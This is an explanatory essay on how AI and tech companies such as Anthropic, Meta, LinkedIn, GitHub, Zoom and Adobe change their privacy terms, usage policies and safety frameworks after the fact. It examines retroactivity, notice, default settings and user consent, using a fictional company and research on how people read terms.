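# Retroactive changes to AI companies' promises, and how far voluntary commitments bind

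## What AI companies promise and how the promises can be changed

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish promises about what will happen to the things people type into a chatbot, how customers may use a model, and which safeguards must exist before a more powerful model goes on sale. Most of these promises are in documents that the company wrote and can rewrite on its own.

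Wrenfield, a fictional chatbot company, launches with a privacy policy that includes the sentence "We do not use your conversations to train our models." For two years, people type in medical worries, draft contracts and code from their jobs. Then Wrenfield changes the sentence to "We may use your conversations to improve our models" and updates the date at the top of the page. The old conversations are still on its servers, and the new sentence does not make clear whether Wrenfield intends to use them. Users who never reread the policy will not know it has changed.

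### What training on conversations involves

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Engineers train the model by running enormous amounts of text through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions improve. Some of that text can come from users. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, a help page from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, lists the sources as public web pages, datasets licensed from other businesses, material from users and paid workers, and the chats of people who allow their use. Anthropic says that the model learns general patterns and does not keep text the way a database does, and that the company detaches each chat from the user's ID before using it. Even without the ID, someone who has described an illness and named an employer may still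 be recognisable, which is presumably why Anthropic also filters or obscures sensitive details.

Training is hard to undo, which matters when judging a changed promise. Users who switch off Claude's training setting keep their chats out of future training, but according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, their data stays in training that has already started and in models already trained on it. If Wrenfield restored its old sentence a week after editing it, a model trained on the archive during that week would stay as it was.

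Wrenfield's original promise would be unusual today. Companies train most major chatbots on consumer conversations by default, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). Under this opt-out arrangement, training happens unless the user refuses, whereas an opt-in arrangement requires the user's agreement first. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both allow training on a user's conversations unless the user opts out.

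### Three families of promise

Companies make promises about data to their users in privacy policies, terms of service and settings pages. If Wrenfield broke one, both its users and a regulator could object. In the United States the regulator is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people about something that matters to their choices, and unfair if it causes them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC often settles such cases with a consent order, which binds the named company for years and carries penalties for violations.

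A user acting alone is in a weaker position. OpenAI states that its privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms", which makes it harder for a user to sue for breach of contract over a sentence in that policy. The same terms send most disputes to individual arbitration, a private hearing instead of court, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. They also bar class actions and cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the past year's payments, whichever is more. Anthropic sends disputes to the courts in San Francisco and has a similar cap based on six months' payments. A person on a free plan can therefore recover at most $100 under either contract, except where local law overrides the cap.

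A usage policy is a company's published rules on what its models may and may not be used for. In contract terms, these rules are mostly obligations that customers owe to the company. Anthropic makes its policy part of the consumer agreement, and OpenAI can suspend or close the account of a user who breaks its rules. But outsiders also read a usage policy as a statement of what the company will refuse to sell. If Wrenfield bans the use of its models for mass surveillance, its employees and civil-liberties groups will take that to mean that Wrenfield will not supply a surveillance agency. If Wrenfield then quietly deletes the ban, its customers have no grounds for complaint, since they may now do more than before. The people under surveillance may have strong objections, but they never had an agreement with Wrenfield.

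A third kind of document, the safety framework, is a published policy that ties a company's safeguards against the gravest dangers to how dangerous its models have become. It usually sets capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A framework may also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic had an unconditional pause commitment until it rewrote its policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

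Anthropic published the first framework of this type in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The twelve documents differ a good deal. The evaluation group METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

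It is less clear whom a safety framework is addressed to, since nobody signs it and governments, the public and the company's own staff all read it. Until recently, only employees had a formal channel for complaint, and only at companies that had given them one. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the state has grounds to object if one of them does not.

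### The power to amend

Nearly every consumer agreement of this sort has a unilateral amendment clause, which lets the company change the agreement or policy without the other side agreeing again. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice, by email or inside the product, of changes that "materially adversely impact" the user. Its other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. Anthropic may revise its consumer terms "at our discretion", and users accept the new terms by continuing to use Claude after the company posts them or gives notice of them. Under both agreements, a user who objects must stop using the service.

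OpenAI's clause depends on whether a change is material, a concept that recurs throughout consumer law. A change is material if it is likely to affect a reasonable person's decision to use the product or share data. Wrenfield's edit about training looks material on any reading, and a corrected postal address does not. Many changes could fall between these two, and the company is the first to decide whether a change is material.

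Safety frameworks are just as open to revision. METR found that all twelve provide for updates. Microsoft, for instance, says scientific advances may "remove the need for existing requirements" as well as add new ones. Anthropic calls its policy a living document, and the change log in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* records eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. These revisions both loosened and tightened the policy. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that one of its security standards had to protect against. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

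Companies have good reasons to keep their promises open to amendment. Laws change, products gain features, and some early rules turn out badly. Anthropic, for example, dropped a three-month testing cycle because it had pushed teams to test often rather than well. But the same clause also lets a company change a promise merely because it has become expensive to keep. Economists and political scientists call a promise a credible commitment when others can rely on it because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. By that definition, the credibility of Wrenfield's privacy policy depends on its wording, on what the archive is worth to Wrenfield, and on what the company would lose in customers and penalties by using it.

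### Four acts that look alike

Wrenfield could do four quite different things with its promise about conversations, and public arguments about AI companies often run them together.

The company could simply break the promise. Suppose engineers start training on conversations in month eighteen, while the old promise is still on the website. Editing the policy in month twenty-four doesn't undo that breach. The main difficulty is proving it, because outsiders cannot see what went into a training run. The facts may come out only through a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator's demand for records.

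Or Wrenfield could keep its promise for two years, then announce that it may train on conversations begun after 1 March, and leave earlier ones out of training. This is a forward-looking change, which applies only to what users do after it takes effect. People who dislike it can stop using the service, or opt out if Wrenfield lets them. Such a change can still affect old conversations. When Anthropic changed its training terms in August 2025, it applied them to "new or resumed" chats, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), so an old conversation comes under the new terms once the user resumes it.

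A retroactive change applies to data users provided, or actions the company took, under the earlier promise. Wrenfield makes one if it relies on the edited sentence to train its next model on the two-year archive. The same edit could be forward-looking if the engineers used only conversations that took place after it. The FTC warned in 2024 that making a retroactive change surreptitiously may be unfair or deceptive. A change can also be retroactive without involving user data. If Wrenfield tests a new model, finds that it has crossed a capability threshold, and then raises the threshold until the model falls below it, the company is judging its past conduct by a rule it wrote afterwards.

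Wrenfield could also have included an exception in its original policy, such as "We may make exceptions to keep our service safe." If it then used some flagged chats to train a filter for abusive messages, it would not have changed the policy, or broken it if the exception covers that use. Wording that releases a company from a commitment in stated circumstances is called an escape clause. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, the company will train on chats flagged for safety review and chats the user has sent in as feedback, even after the user opts out. In a safety framework, the stated circumstance may be a rival's conduct. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model where necessary if it has a clear lead over its competitors, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. When a commitment has an escape clause like these, the dispute is about how broad the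 exception is and who decides that it applies.

A company can also combine these acts. Wrenfield might train first and amend its promise later to cover itself. Or it might add an exception to a firm promise in March and rely on that exception in June. Its conduct in June would then comply with the text, so the March amendment is what needs examining.

### What to ask of a change

Headlines about a "new privacy policy" or a "weakened safety pledge" rarely give enough information to tell these acts apart. It helps to check first which accounts and data the change affects, and from what date. Anthropic's 2025 update covered its Free, Pro and Max plans but not its business services. For users who allowed training, it lengthened the retention of new and resumed chats from 30 days to five years. The same check is useful for changes that favour the user. If Wrenfield promised to delete its archive,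 it would matter whether the promise covered models already trained on it.

Companies also differ in whom they tell about a change, and how. Wrenfield changed a date at the top of a page, while Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up and gave them until 8 October 2025, nearly six weeks, to respond. A pop-up may still inform users less than its designers hoped if they click through it quickly.

A user also needs to know whether they could refuse a change and what they would lose by refusing. Users can sometimes refuse one part of an update but not another. Claude users could say no to training, keep the service and stay on the 30-day retention period. But they could not keep the old terms of service, and after the deadline Anthropic required them to make a selection before they could continue. Outside observers may also describe a change differently from the company. Anthropic presented the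 update as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025) described a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for an archive that tracks changes to online terms.

Safety frameworks often name who must approve a change, while the consumer terms quoted above do not. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Among the clauses that METR collected, Magic, a developer of coding models, requires board approval and advice from outside experts before it raises a threshold. In the same collection, Microsoft has its Chief Responsible AI Officer review updates, and xAI states only that it intends to publish them. Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and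 a justification within 30 days.

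## When new data terms reach information already given

A change in data terms is retroactive if the company relies on the new terms to use information in a way that was ruled out by its promise at the time the user provided it. The date the new use begins does not show whether the change is retroactive, because every use under new terms begins after they take effect. Suppose Wrenfield announces that "from 1 March, we will use conversations to improve our models". This could mean that it will use only conversations that take place from that date, or that it will also start training on its two-year archive.

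Wrenfield could write to each user, ask for consent to train on their old conversations, and use only those of the people who agreed. The change would still be retroactive, because Wrenfield collected the data under the old promise, but few users would have grounds to complain. Complaints are usually about retroactive changes where the company never asked for consent, or asked in a way that was easy to miss.

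The earlier promise may also be vague or missing. Someone who joined a social network in 2005 received no promise about generative AI, because hardly anyone had thought of it. If the network now trains on that person's old posts, it is using them in a way the person could not have foreseen, but it may not be contradicting anything it wrote.

### Anthropic's update of August 2025

In its *Privacy Policy* (2024), effective 13 May 2024, Anthropic promised not to train its models on what users typed or on Claude's replies. It made exceptions for conversations flagged for safety review, material that users had reported to it (for example, through the feedback buttons), and users who had explicitly opted in. Anthropic also made the promise in at least one contract, an earlier version of its consumer terms for UK residents, where it agreed not to train on users' non-public material unless they had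 sent it as feedback or it had been flagged for review. In the same terms, it promised 30 days' notice of most changes likely to affect users' legal rights.

Anthropic had by then changed its retention rules in users' favour. According to an older support page, it automatically deleted consumer chats within 90 days, and a later update cut the default to 30. Anthropic had also set itself apart from its competitors by not training on users' chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*, which reported the change to that policy. Both practices gave people who disliked having their chats used for training a reason to choose Claude.

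On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on the chats and Claude Code programming sessions of consumers who allowed it. Anthropic exempted everything sold under its commercial terms: Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education, and access through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. The exemption also covered API access bought through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. The new terms could therefore apply to a draft contract that an employee pasted into a personal account but not to the same draft pasted into a work account.

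Anthropic said it wanted more data to make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and to improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the new five-year retention period would support the same work. These are believable reasons for wanting the data, but they do not explain why the switch that permitted training was already on when users first saw it. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), published the day of the announcement, reported that users had to uncheck a toggle in the pop-up to keep their chats out of training.

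According to the same report, existing users had until 28 September to decide. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, its running log of changes, the company listed the new date as one of "two minor updates" and gave no reason. The extra ten days favoured users, but the announcement is still dated 28 August and now mentions only the October deadline, so someone reading it today cannot tell that Anthropic has edited it. Wheeler, who recorded the change for an archive of online terms, gave another effective date, 25 September.

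The arrangement was still in place in July 2026, when Anthropic updated its privacy policy and told users that its commitments had not changed, including that users control whether their conversations are used for training. This is true of the commitments made since October 2025, but a user who joined in 2024 had a stronger commitment on training.

### Whether users opted in

Anthropic describes the people whose chats it uses as having agreed, with the phrase "if you choose to allow us to" in its change log. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* first lists users who choose to allow training, and later those who join by "otherwise explicitly opting in", for instance as trusted testers. The word "otherwise" implies that Anthropic also counts leaving the switch on as an explicit opt-in.

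Nearly all outsiders called Anthropic's policy of training on Claude chats opt-out, including Wheeler and heise online, which did so in its headline. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* said Claude conversations go into training "by default, unless you opt out". ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025) made the same point in its title.

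Anthropic's description is based on what happened to people who ignored the pop-up. The new terms did not apply to existing users until they accepted them, and after 8 October they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. Ignoring the pop-up did not allow Anthropic to train on anyone's chats. The other description is based on what happened to people who clicked "accept" and left the training switch as it was. Anthropic could train on their chats even though they had made no decision about training.

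Opt-out is the better name because Claude's users had to accept the new terms as a whole but did not have to agree to training, which is what the dispute is about. Anthropic's own contract also uses the term, reserving the right to train "unless you opt out". Still, the forced choice gave users one more chance to notice the change than they would get from a company that simply changes a default. How many of them noticed is a question for the research on default settings.

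### A conversation that spans both sets of terms

Anthropic applied its new terms only to "new or resumed" chats, so they did not cover conversations that users never reopened. A resumed chat, however, contains messages from before the change as well as after it.

Suppose a Claude user had a long conversation about a diagnosis in June 2025. In late October, after accepting the new terms with the training setting on, she asks one more question in the same chat. Whether Anthropic may now train on the June messages depends on three documents.

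The training clause in the consumer terms covers "Materials", defined as everything the user submits and everything Claude produces in return. The clause has no cut-off date, so taken alone it would cover the June messages even if she had never reopened the chat. The announcement limits the update to new or resumed chats, but it does not separate the old part of a resumed chat from the new part. According to the help page on training, the data Anthropic may use "includes the entire related conversation", along with attached content and the user's style preferences. That wording was already on the page in December 2025.

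So the June messages become usable. Anthropic does not say this explicitly about resumed chats, and a lawyer could argue that the update covers only what the user adds after resuming, but it is hard to see what "entire" would then mean. The broad reading is also more natural given how chatbots work. When someone continues a conversation, the software normally sends the earlier messages to the model with the new one, so the October answer would draw on the June text. That answer would be of little use for training without the messages that led up to it.

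By the definition above, the change is retroactive for those forty messages, because the user wrote them while Anthropic was promising not to train on them and the new terms allow it. Anthropic could fairly reply that she had notice, left the switch on and chose to reopen the chat. Those facts bear on whether she consented, but they don't make the change any less retroactive. They are also rather weak evidence of consent. People return to an old chat because the background is already there, and someone adding a single line in October may have no idea that it lets Anthropic train on everything she wrote in June.

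Anthropic could have trained only on exchanges after the change, or warned users when they reopened an older chat. It did exclude dormant chats, which probably make up most of the archive. But the contract's training clause has no date, so that protection comes from the announcement and the help pages, and Anthropic has already rewritten the announcement once.

A user who knows the rule can avoid its effect by turning the switch off before reopening the chat, which leaves only the exceptions for flagged chats and feedback. She can also start a new chat and paste in only what she needs, or use an incognito chat, which Anthropic does not use to improve Claude even when the switch is on.

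The problem continued after October 2025. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the five-year retention period applies to new or resumed chats "after the model training setting has been enabled". If a person refuses training for two years and then changes her mind, any old chat she resumes would apparently be covered, including chats from the years when she refused.

New data terms can reach old chats for longer than the 30-day figure might suggest. In October 2025 Anthropic stated on its retention page that it would keep the chats of people who refused training for up to 30 days. By July 2026 it had removed that line and applied the 30-day limit to chats that the user deletes. The earlier line can hardly have meant that every chat disappeared after a month, since users would then have had no older chats to resume. A chat seems to stay on the servers until its owner deletes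 it.

### Meta, LinkedIn and GitHub

Meta changed its terms in the same autumn. On 1 October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI, the chatbot built into Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and its Ray-Ban Display glasses, to choose the ads and recommendations they see. According to Fortune (2025), Meta would start notifying users on 7 October and start using their conversations this way on 16 December, ten weeks later. Meta said it would not use conversations from before 16 December (MacRumors, 2025) or target ads based on sensitive subjects such as health, political views or sexual orientation.

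Meta therefore drew a clearer line than Anthropic on the date of the data. It excluded two years' worth of chats with its assistant. A long-running conversation could still begin before 16 December and continue after it, but Meta's exclusion depends on when a conversation takes place, which ought to protect the older part.

Meta's users had a worse position on refusal. They could not opt out, and anyone who objected had to stop using Meta AI altogether. Proton, a company that sells privacy software, notes that people can turn down ad personalisation in the apps' settings, though only as far as Meta allows. The change took effect that December nearly everywhere except the EU, the UK and South Korea. (Meta's training of models on Europeans' public posts is a different practice, which has led to court cases of its own.)

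The lack of a choice drew most of the criticism. On 30 October, 36 advocacy groups asked the FTC to halt the plan, the Electronic Privacy Information Center announced (EPIC, 2025). In their letter, the groups also attacked the notice. EPIC wrote that Meta had emailed users a single sentence on the subject: "We'll start using your interactions with AIs to personalize your experiences and ads." The sentence is fairly clear, but it doesn't mention a way to refuse, and Meta didn't offer one.

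LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, applied its new terms to much older data. On 17 September 2025 it changed its terms so that from 3 November it could train generative AI models on the profiles and posts of members in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK, Canada and Hong Kong. It was already training on its US members' data, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU and UK Users’ Data* (2025), and had delayed doing so elsewhere for nearly a year while it talked to regulators. The change did not cover private messages, as AlternativeTo's *LinkedIn will now use your data for AI training & ad personalization* noted.

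LinkedIn's start date of 3 November applied to the training, not the data. The Dutch data protection authority warned, in remarks reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that LinkedIn wanted to use information going back to 2003. Monique Verdier, the authority's vice-chair, objected that people had shared it without foreseeing this use. The case fits the Wrenfield sentence about 1 March almost exactly. A member who read only "from 3 November" could have thought the change applied only to future posts, when it covered everything public that the member had put on the site in two decades.

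It is less clear whether LinkedIn broke its word. In 2024 it pledged to leave the EU, Switzerland and the UK out of its AI training "until further notice", according to Tar (2025), in *LinkedIn to expand AI training to EU and UK*. Training on posts that European members wrote over the following year, while that pledge was in force, is retroactive by any definition. But LinkedIn had promised to refrain only until it gave notice, which it then did. It had made no promise about AI when members wrote posts in 2003 or 2010, so the main objection to training on those is Verdier's, about foresight.

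LinkedIn turned the new use on for everyone and let members opt out. In Europe it relied on "legitimate interest", a ground in data-protection law that allows a company to process personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. PPC Land reported that the same setting controls whether LinkedIn may pass members' data to Microsoft for training. According to TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to start to train its AI on member profiles*, opting out applies only to data that LinkedIn collects afterwards, so it would not protect a member's earlier posts.

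In 2026 GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts programmers' code, made a similar change to its coding assistant Copilot. It had said it would not train on data from any Copilot plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), a developer blog article. On 25 March 2026 it announced that from 24 April it would train on the interactions of Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The change did not apply to Business and Enterprise customers, or to students and teachers with free Pro accounts, heise online's *Only with opt-out* reported.

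GitHub defended its new approach by pointing out that after it trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees, programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages. It also argued that the approach "aligns with established industry practices". That was accurate by 2026, in part because companies such as Anthropic had given up the stricter practice the year before, and each company that changes its default makes it easier for the next to call the change normal.

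Users who had already opted out of letting GitHub collect this data for product improvement were automatically kept out of training. But that older setting implies that GitHub held some interaction data from before the change, and its announcement does not fully settle what happens to that data. "From April 24 onward, interaction data [...] will be used" could mean that GitHub will use only data collected from that date, or that it will start using both old and new data on that date. The first reading is more likely, because GitHub goes on to describe the data it "may collect".

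As with resumed chats in Claude, old code can become available for training when someone works on it again with Copilot. GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is only being stored, and says it chose that phrase deliberately. When a programmer opens a private project with Copilot running, the assistant processes the surrounding code to make suggestions, and that code becomes interaction data, which GitHub may use for training. A file written in 2019 can therefore enter training because its owner corrected a line in it in May 2026, and the owner is unlikely to have that in mind while making the correction.

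| Change | Starting date | Data reached | Default | Notice | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans: training | On acceptance; choice compulsory after 8 October 2025 | New chats, and resumed chats with their earlier messages | On | Pop-up and email, from 28 August 2025 | Switch off training and keep the service |
| Meta AI: ads and recommendations | 16 December 2025 | Conversations from that date | On | In-product notices and emails, from 7 October 2025 | Stop using Meta AI |
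| LinkedIn in Europe, Canada and Hong Kong: training | 3 November 2025 | Profiles and public posts, as far back as 2003 | On | New terms, 17 September 2025 | Opt out, reportedly for later data only |
| GitHub Copilot individual plans: training | 24 April 2026 | Interactions, probably from that date, including older code in use | On | Announcement, 25 March 2026 | Opt out and keep all features |

No company is best in every column. Meta was the most careful about old data but offered the least choice. LinkedIn offered a choice but reached further back into old data than any other company. Anthropic and GitHub let people refuse and keep using the product, but their rules still cover some older material.

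Anthropic and GitHub also exempted business customers from their new data terms. Companies that buy software for thousands of employees have lawyers who read the terms, and they can take a large contract elsewhere. A person on a free plan has no such leverage, which may be the simplest explanation for the exemption.

### Why withdrawal works only forwards

All of this would matter less if people could take their data back after discovering a change. They can do so only in part.

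Claude users can withdraw their chats from future training in two ways. If they delete a chat, it disappears from their history at once, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days, and the company will not use it to train future models. If they turn off the training switch, their chats stay in their history, but Anthropic will not use them in future training. Anthropic explains on its settings page that this includes chats it stored while the switch was on. Neither step affects training already under way or finished.

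Deletion also has exceptions. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its systems have flagged them as breaking its rules, and keeps the scores those systems assigned for up to seven years. When a user rates an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the whole conversation with the rating for up to five years. It may keep other chats where the law or a dispute requires it.

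Anthropic detaches chats from users' IDs before training on them, so it can keep its promise about deleted chats only if it can match a deleted conversation to the detached copy. It may well have a way to do this, but its retention page does not describe one, and users cannot check.

The limit on trained models comes from how training adjusts a model's internal numbers. The software works through the text in batches, and each batch starts from the numbers the last one left. A chat in one of those batches changes a vast set of numbers by tiny amounts, and every later adjustment builds on those changes, so there is no separate entry for an engineer to find and erase. To get exactly the model that would have existed without the chat, engineers would have to return to a copy saved before that batch and repeat all the training that followed. For a large model, this is far too expensive to do whenever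 one user asks.

Deleting a conversation therefore keeps it out of a training run only if the user does so before the run begins, and Anthropic doesn't tell users when a run is about to begin. Suppose that Anthropic starts a run on 1 November that includes the conversation of the woman with the diagnosis. On 15 November she reads about the rule on resumed chats and deletes hers. It leaves her history that day and the company's storage by the middle of December, but the November run continues with her messages, and the resulting model goes on sale. A run that starts in January leaves them out. If she had deleted the chat on 31 October, the November run would have left them out too.

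One chat among millions usually has a negligible effect on a model, and the effect disappears from the product once the company replaces that model with one trained without the chat. Unusual text is a greater worry, because models sometimes memorise it and can reproduce it. Anthropic's filtering of sensitive details matters for this reason, since it happens before training and deletion may come too late.

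"Forwards" also means different things at different companies. At Anthropic it means future training runs, so opting out today keeps years of stored chats out of the next run. At LinkedIn, if TechRadar's account is right, it means future data, so anything the company collected before the opt-out stays available for every later run. LinkedIn's version protects users much less, although a settings page could describe both in nearly the same words. GitHub says it does not use interaction data "from users who opt out", which may or may not cover data it collected before they opted out.

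Users who withdraw consent do not necessarily have a legal remedy for training that has already happened. Anthropic's 2024 privacy policy included the typical warning that withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. A user who agreed in September and withdrew in November has no claim over October's training based on the withdrawal alone. If the company never had the right to use the data, a regulator can act, and the FTC has in some cases ordered companies to delete the models trained on it.

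## Notice, default settings and whether users consented

A company that trains on data it had promised not to use will want to show that its users agreed. That could mean that a message about the change reached them, that they understood it well enough to say what would now happen to their chats, or that they could refuse without giving up something they needed. It could also mean that they actually agreed, by doing something they would not have done if they had objected.

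A change can meet one of these conditions and fail the next. In June 2024 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, showed its customers a pop-up about its terms of use. According to Thacker (2024), many of them first learned from it that Adobe could access what they create, but it did not explain how or why Adobe did so. Meta's one-sentence email in 2025 about chatbot conversations and ads was easier to understand, but users could not refuse the change. Claude's users could refuse training that autumn, but the switch was already on, so they could click through the pop-up without making a decision about it. In July 2026 Meta released an image tool that could draw on other people's Instagram content, and did not show them a pop-up. *Muse highlights privacy, copyright issues in AI training* (Davison, 2026) reported that Meta automatically opted in everyone with a public account. Meta paused the feature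 after complaints.

### How much people take in

In the best-known experiment on reading terms, reported in *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called "NameDrop" and recorded what they did with its privacy policy and terms of service. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern, in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. The sign-up page offered a "quick join" button, a design called a clickwrap, which lets people accept a document without opening it. Seventy-four percent of participants used it and skipped the privacy policy.

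The researchers showed the terms of service to every participant, so nobody could skip them in the same way. People spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% accepted. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed these clauses. The few who declined the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them. Reading may have made them refuse, or wary people may both read more and refuse more.

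In a later study with the same fictitious network, the researchers asked for a kidney or a limb instead, and 83.4% of participants accepted, according to York University (2022). The acceptance figures are weaker evidence than they seem, since a participant who noticed the kidney clause could have accepted it anyway, knowing that no court would enforce it. The 98% figure is harder to dismiss. Still, the participants were joining a new service that held none of their data, and a user with two years of medical questions on Wrenfield's servers has more reason to read carefully.

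But people may read even less when a company changes its terms. In the first study, participants who felt overloaded with information were less likely both to read terms when signing up and to read changes to terms and privacy policies. According to UConn Today, Oeldorf-Hirsch concluded that the practice of giving people notice and leaving the choice to them "is broken". The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people learn almost nothing from a long document behind an "accept" button. It did not test a short message about one change, which might work much better.

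### What the chatbot companies disclose, and what they switch on

Chatbot users have more to read than NameDrop users did. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that appeared only there. They collected 28 documents and coded them by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

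King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, counting Anthropic's change that autumn. The only evidence for Amazon is a notice in its chatbot's interface, because its written policies did not mention AI training, and the paper's table marks Amazon as "Not Specified". The paper is also inconsistent about Google, which has an opt-out according to the table but no clear way to reach it according to the text. The finding is solid for the other four, though the study examined what companies write, which may differ from what they do.

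Changes are hard to follow partly because companies describe their practices across several documents. OpenAI's practices were spread over at least six. In nearly every case, the researchers found practices in a help page or product notice that the main policy left out. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to these secondary pages, so a user who read every email could still miss a change in how a company trains on chats.

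King and colleagues also argue that default settings decide the outcome for most people. "Defaults are sticky", they write, because few users change a setting, particularly one whose effects they cannot see. They cite Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 work on how the presentation of a choice influences it, but did not measure what chatbot users do. They also object to OpenAI's label for its training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think is meant to make people feel guilty about refusing. OpenAI's motive is hard to know, but the label mentions a benefit and leaves out the risks.

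An experiment at Wrenfield could show how much of the apparent agreement comes from the default. Suppose the company randomly sets the training switch to "on" for half its users and "off" for the rest. A month later, 80% of the first group and 10% of the second have training on. Then roughly 10% of users want training enough to switch it on, and 20% dislike it enough to switch it off. The other 70% keep whichever setting they were given. If Wrenfield had tried only the "on" setting, it could have accurately announced that 80% of users allow training, but it would have known little about what they wanted.

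Even that experiment would not show why the 70% did nothing. Some would not have seen the switch, some would not care, and some would trust the company to have picked a sensible setting. Only people who saw the switch and left it alone have consented in any strong sense, and a company could estimate how many did by asking a sample of the 70% what the setting does. Anthropic and GitHub could provide part of the answer by publishing how many users they asked and how many switched training off.

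### Clauses that users found

Sometimes a few people do read the terms, and what they find spreads quickly. Since 2023, several companies have rewritten a clause within days or months of users noticing it. In these disputes, it helps to distinguish what the text permitted, what users feared, and what the company intended.

Zoom, the video-call company, changed its online terms in March 2023, but the change drew little attention until August. The disputed clause, section 10.4, gave Zoom a perpetual licence over "Customer Content", its term for material such as customers' audio, video and chat. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2023), the permitted purposes included machine learning and AI training. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that users worried about therapy sessions and legal discussions held on Zoom, and there was no clear way to opt out.

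Zoom's explanation was much narrower than the wording of its terms. The company pointed to another permission, covering "Service Generated Data", which its chief product officer, Smita Hashim, described to customers as telemetry and diagnostics, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Hashim wrote that Section 10.4 was there so that Zoom could offer services such as meeting recordings without questions about usage rights. Hashim's example of machine learning, quoted in ITPro's *Zoom rejects claims AI training policy is mandatory after users vent confusion*, was software that scans webinar invitations for spam and fraud. Zoom may well have intended only such uses, but a licence lets a company do whatever its wording covers, including things it has not yet thought of.

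On 7 August Zoom promised not to train on audio, video or chats "without your consent". The next day a user on its forum, in the thread *Updated Terms and Services* (2023), asked when they were supposed to give it. The question was fair because a company could claim that accepting the terms was enough. By 11 August Zoom had removed the condition. Zoom (2023) now stated that it did not use customers' audio, video, chats, screen sharing or attachments to train its own or anyone else's AI models, but it did not mention telemetry.

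Adobe changed its terms on 17 February 2024, but most users learned of it only in June, from a pop-up they had to accept to go on using the software. They then noticed a licence to use, modify and "create derivative works based on" their content, solely for "operating or improving" Adobe's services, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Photographers Outraged by Adobe’s New Privacy and Content Terms* (2024). Photographers and designers were angry, fearing that Adobe was claiming their work or using it to train Firefly, its image generator. The recent changes had little to do with either fear, according to Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024). Adobe said it needed such a licence for ordinary tasks like making thumbnails, and that it had never trained generative AI on customers' content.

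But training an image generator is one way of "improving" a service, so the old wording did not clearly rule it out. Adobe's strategy chief, Scott Belsky, acknowledged in PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* (2024) that people were "justifiably concerned." On 18 June Adobe added a promise not to use its licence to train generative AI on customers' content, except at their request. It put the promise in the binding text as well as in the plain-language notes beside it, which have no legal force.

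The terms that Adobe (2025) published sixteen months later still rule out training generative AI on customers' files, except those submitted to its stock-image marketplace. They also let Adobe analyse files stored in its cloud to improve its products, unless the customer opts out. Adobe can still amend these terms, and a customer who disagrees with the changes must stop using the software.

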